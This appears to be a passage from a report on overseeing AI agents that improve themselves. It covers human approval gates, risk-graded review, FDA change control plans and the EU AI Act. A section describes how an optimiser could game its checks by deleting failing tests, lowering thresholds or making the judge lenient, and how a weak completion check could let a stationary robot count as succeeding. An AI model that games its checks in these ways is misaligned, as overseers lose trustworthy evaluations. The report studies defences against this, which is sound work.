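| Model and measure | Old prompt | Old prompt, run again | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8: asked a clarifying question | 145 | 128 | 101 |
| Claude Opus 4.8: should have asked but didn't | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6: asked a clarifying question | 69 | 68 | 37 |
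| GPT-5.6: should have asked but didn't | 15 | 17 | 24 |

Rerunning the old prompt with Claude reduced the number of clarifying questions by 17. A simple before-and-after comparison would therefore have attributed a reduction of 44 to the new prompt, when the fairer figure is 27. The new prompt also made both models skip necessary questions more often. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a wrong guess does, and the team concluded that experts should decide before any release.

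AskALCF also drafts additions to the assistant's documentation, but the account that drafts them can't merge them. The people responsible for those files must approve each one. No addition has yet been approved this way and reached the live assistant, so the paper's results come from offline tests and don't show how well the approval step works in routine use.

### A/B Agent: people block only system-level risks

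Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, gives people a narrower role. *A/B Agent* (Jiang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that designs strategies for recommending products to viewers. The agent changes the recommendation system and adds to a store of past experiments, while its own model, prompts and tuning rules stay fixed. Before a strategy goes live, automatic rules check it and experts look for risks to the system. The experts can block a strategy, but they don't edit it or judge whether it will be profitable. A live test on 10% of traffic measures its profitability.

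The agent ran five rounds of tests in eight days, and its last strategy raised the value of sales by 4.8% (confidence interval 2.4% to 7.3%). Human experts ran ten rounds in 14 days and reached 2.7% (−0.2% to 5.6%). The intervals overlap, so the difference in sales could be due to chance. The agent finished sooner because it needed fewer rounds, although each took slightly longer on average (1.6 days compared with 1.4). The agent also designed the strategies, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the narrower approval rule.

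A narrow veto suits this kind of work because each round produces a measured result within a day or two, and a poor recommendation does a viewer little harm. The agent's second strategy raised sales by 2.6%, while all four guardrail measures, such as viewing time, fell slightly. None of the falls was clearly larger than chance could explain, and later strategies did better on these measures. The refund agent, by contrast, would pay out real money during such a round, and its ratings might improve because it was paying too much.

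### Reviewers who approve by habit

A reviewer who has to approve every change may stop reading them, and the approval record won't show whether they did. If 95% of the changes that reach the reviewer are sound, someone who approves everything will be right 95% of the time. The harm from the other 5% may appear weeks later or never be discovered, so the reviewer gets little feedback on those mistakes.

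The shop can test its reviewers by occasionally giving them a candidate change with a known fault, in a review queue that can't release anything. If they catch 6 of 20 such faults, their true catch rate is probably between 12% and 54%. That range is wide, but it shows that the shop shouldn't count on them to catch most faults.

Changing the reviewer's task should also help. The reviewer could see the conversations in which the two versions behave differently, not just the optimiser's summary. Before seeing the results, they could write down which cases they expect the edit to change, much as AskALCF's team names its targets in advance. A request that nobody answers should expire rather than be approved by default. Most importantly, the shop can send reviewers fewer changes.

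### Grading approval by possible harm

To decide which changes need a reviewer, the shop can compare the harm that review prevents with what it costs. Review is worthwhile when

p × c × H > R + D

Human review is worthwhile when p × c × H is greater than R + D, where p is the chance that a candidate is harmful despite passing its tests, c is the chance that the reviewer catches the fault, H is the cost of the harm, R is the cost of the review and D is the cost of the delay. Suppose p is 5%, c is 40%, and review and delay together cost £60. If a bad greeting would cost £200 in lost goodwill, review prevents only £4 of harm on average, but if a bad refund rule would cost £20,000, it prevents £400. If the reviewer approves by habit and c falls to 4%, review of the refund rule prevents only £40 of harm on average and is no longer worth £60.

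For the refund agent, the rules might be:

| Change | What could go wrong | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of a greeting | Some customers find it irritating | Software, after tests |
| Memory note about a courier's delays | Wrong answers until someone notices | Software, with an expiry date and weekly spot checks |
| Return period or exclusions | Many wrong refusals or payments | The person responsible for refund policy |
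| Payment limit or access to a new tool | Large losses that the shop can't recover | Two people, one from outside the team |
| Tests, judge or release thresholds | Every later release becomes less reliable | People who don't run the optimiser |

An edit's length is a poor guide to its risk, as Anthropic's two-sentence limit on answers showed. A new greeting could affect payments if it promised that the agent would "always put things right". The shop should treat any edit that changes payment decisions in the tests as high risk. It should also grade the week's changes together, because ten small edits can have a large combined effect.

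The optimiser shouldn't set the risk level, or skip review because it is confident. In AskALCF, an AI judge checks the diagnoses that fixed rules produce. The judge can overturn a diagnosis only when it comes from one of seven kinds of rule whose evidence the judge can check itself. Otherwise, it records its disagreement for a person. Jiang and colleagues also tried letting the judge overturn a diagnosis whenever its stated confidence was high. This didn't work well, partly because the judge's confidence was often highest when it already agreed with the rules.

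### Keeping the proposer away from the gate

A gate can restrain an optimiser only if the optimiser can't change the gate. A program that searches for a higher pass rate can get one by improving the agent, but also by deleting a difficult test, lowering a threshold or making the judge more lenient. If the clearance-goods cases keep failing and the optimiser can edit the test set, it may remove them because that raises the score, without any intention to cheat.

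Wang, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *RegenHarness*, apply this separation to robots. Their updater can propose changes to task templates, to the choice of skills, to recovery after failures and to the information that each component receives. A candidate replaces the current configuration only if it meets four conditions:

- It preserves the rules on safety and evidence.
- It causes no regression on designated tests.
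- It improves a measure chosen in advance.
- It receives authorisation for release.

The updater is not allowed to weaken these conditions, the lower-level safety controls or the commit gate, which determines whether a robot has completed a step. Each mission also keeps the configuration it started with, so an update can't change the rules partway through.

One of the robot's tasks shows why the commit gate needs protection. The robot had to walk a circuit and return to its starting point. It began about 0.23 metres from the goal, and the system counted anything within 0.40 metres as arrival. A check of position alone would have recorded success before the robot moved, so the actual check also required it to leave and come back. If an updater could delete that requirement, a robot that stood still would be recorded as succeeding every time. The task tested the completion check and didn't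 test the updater, so it isn't evidence that the release rule works.

RegenHarness also lets its planner and plugins add restrictions but not remove those set by a lower safety layer. The shop could let its optimiser lower the £200 limit on refunds made without approval, but not raise it. A lower limit would still have to pass the tests, because an agent that sends everything to staff is of little use, even if it is safe.

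An optimiser that can't edit the tests directly may still be able to influence them. It might rewrite a policy document that the judge consults, change the code that records failures, or choose which conversations become test cases. The shop could limit the optimiser's account to reading the learning cases and submitting candidates, and use a separate account to run the tests and make releases.

Sometimes the tests also have to change, as they did when the return period became 60 days. A person should change them separately from any candidate, then score the current version on both the old and new tests. Otherwise, the shop might think the agent improved when the tests only got easier.

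### Changes that the FDA approves in advance

In the US, a manufacturer normally has to submit a significant change to a medical device to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling the changed version. A predetermined change control plan allows the FDA to review future changes along with the original device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is its current guidance on such plans for devices that use AI. A plan has three parts:

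- **Planned modifications.** The manufacturer lists each change it intends to make and the performance that the changed device must reach.
- **Modification protocol.** This sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change.
- **Impact assessment.** This covers the benefits and risks of each change, their combined effect, and how the protocol reduces the risks.

For example, the maker of an agent that advises patients about rashes might plan to retrain it on photographs from more clinics. The protocol would specify the test photographs and the lowest acceptable rate of detecting serious cases. If a retrained version met those terms, the maker could release it without another application.

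According to FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar on an earlier version of the guidance, the ordinary rules apply if a change isn't in the plan, misses its performance target or doesn't follow the planned methods, and the manufacturer may need a new application. Plans are optional, and their legal basis is section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. When a manufacturer seeks clearance for a later device by comparing it with one that has a plan, the comparison uses the version from before any planned changes, much like the fixed reference in a release gate.

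These rules cover only products that count as medical devices, so they might apply to the rash agent. They don't apply to the refund agent or, generally, to an agent that books hospital appointments. They also suit planned changes better than open-ended ones. If an optimiser may rewrite any part of a prompt, its developer can't list the changes beforehand, and the FDA's reviewers decide case by case whether a plan's scope is acceptable.

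The shop could still borrow the format. A manager might approve in advance any edit that only rewords explanations, if it passes a set test and lowers the score on any protected ability by no more than 1 point. Software could then promote those edits immediately, while edits that affect payments would wait for a person's approval.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a similar rule for "high-risk" systems. Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. For a system that continues to learn after release, a change doesn't count as substantial if the provider had already determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation.

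Two other provisions deal with the learning loop. Article 15(4) requires developers of systems that continue to learn to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence future inputs. For example, an agent might get good ratings for giving unnecessary refunds and learn from those ratings to give more. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, under a written monitoring plan.

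The EU has since postponed the main obligations. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the first formal amendments to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new application dates for sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III are:

| High-risk system | Application date |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services | 2 December 2027 |
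| Systems embedded in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

Article 15 is in those sections. Articles 43 and 72 are elsewhere in the Act, but they should have little practical effect before the same dates because the rules that define high-risk systems are in section 1. Providers should check the current wording of all three articles because the Act has been amended.

Under the Act, an agent that ranks job applicants would usually be high-risk, while one that handles ordinary shop refunds would not. The Act does not specify how precisely a provider must describe future changes to the agents it covers. A description such as "The optimiser may edit the prompt" seems too vague to assess, but a provider could not list every possible edit. It is also unclear whether an agent "continues to learn" if its model stays fixed and a person approves each new prompt, since a recital describes such learning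 as automatic adaptation.

Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system it bought takes on the provider's obligations. An employer that runs its own learning loop on a purchased recruitment agent could therefore become responsible for the agent's conformity assessment. The EU's and the FDA's rules do not require a person to approve every update, or set a general figure for how many test cases are enough or how large a loss is acceptable. NIST's 2026 report on monitoring leaves similar questions about thresholds unanswered.
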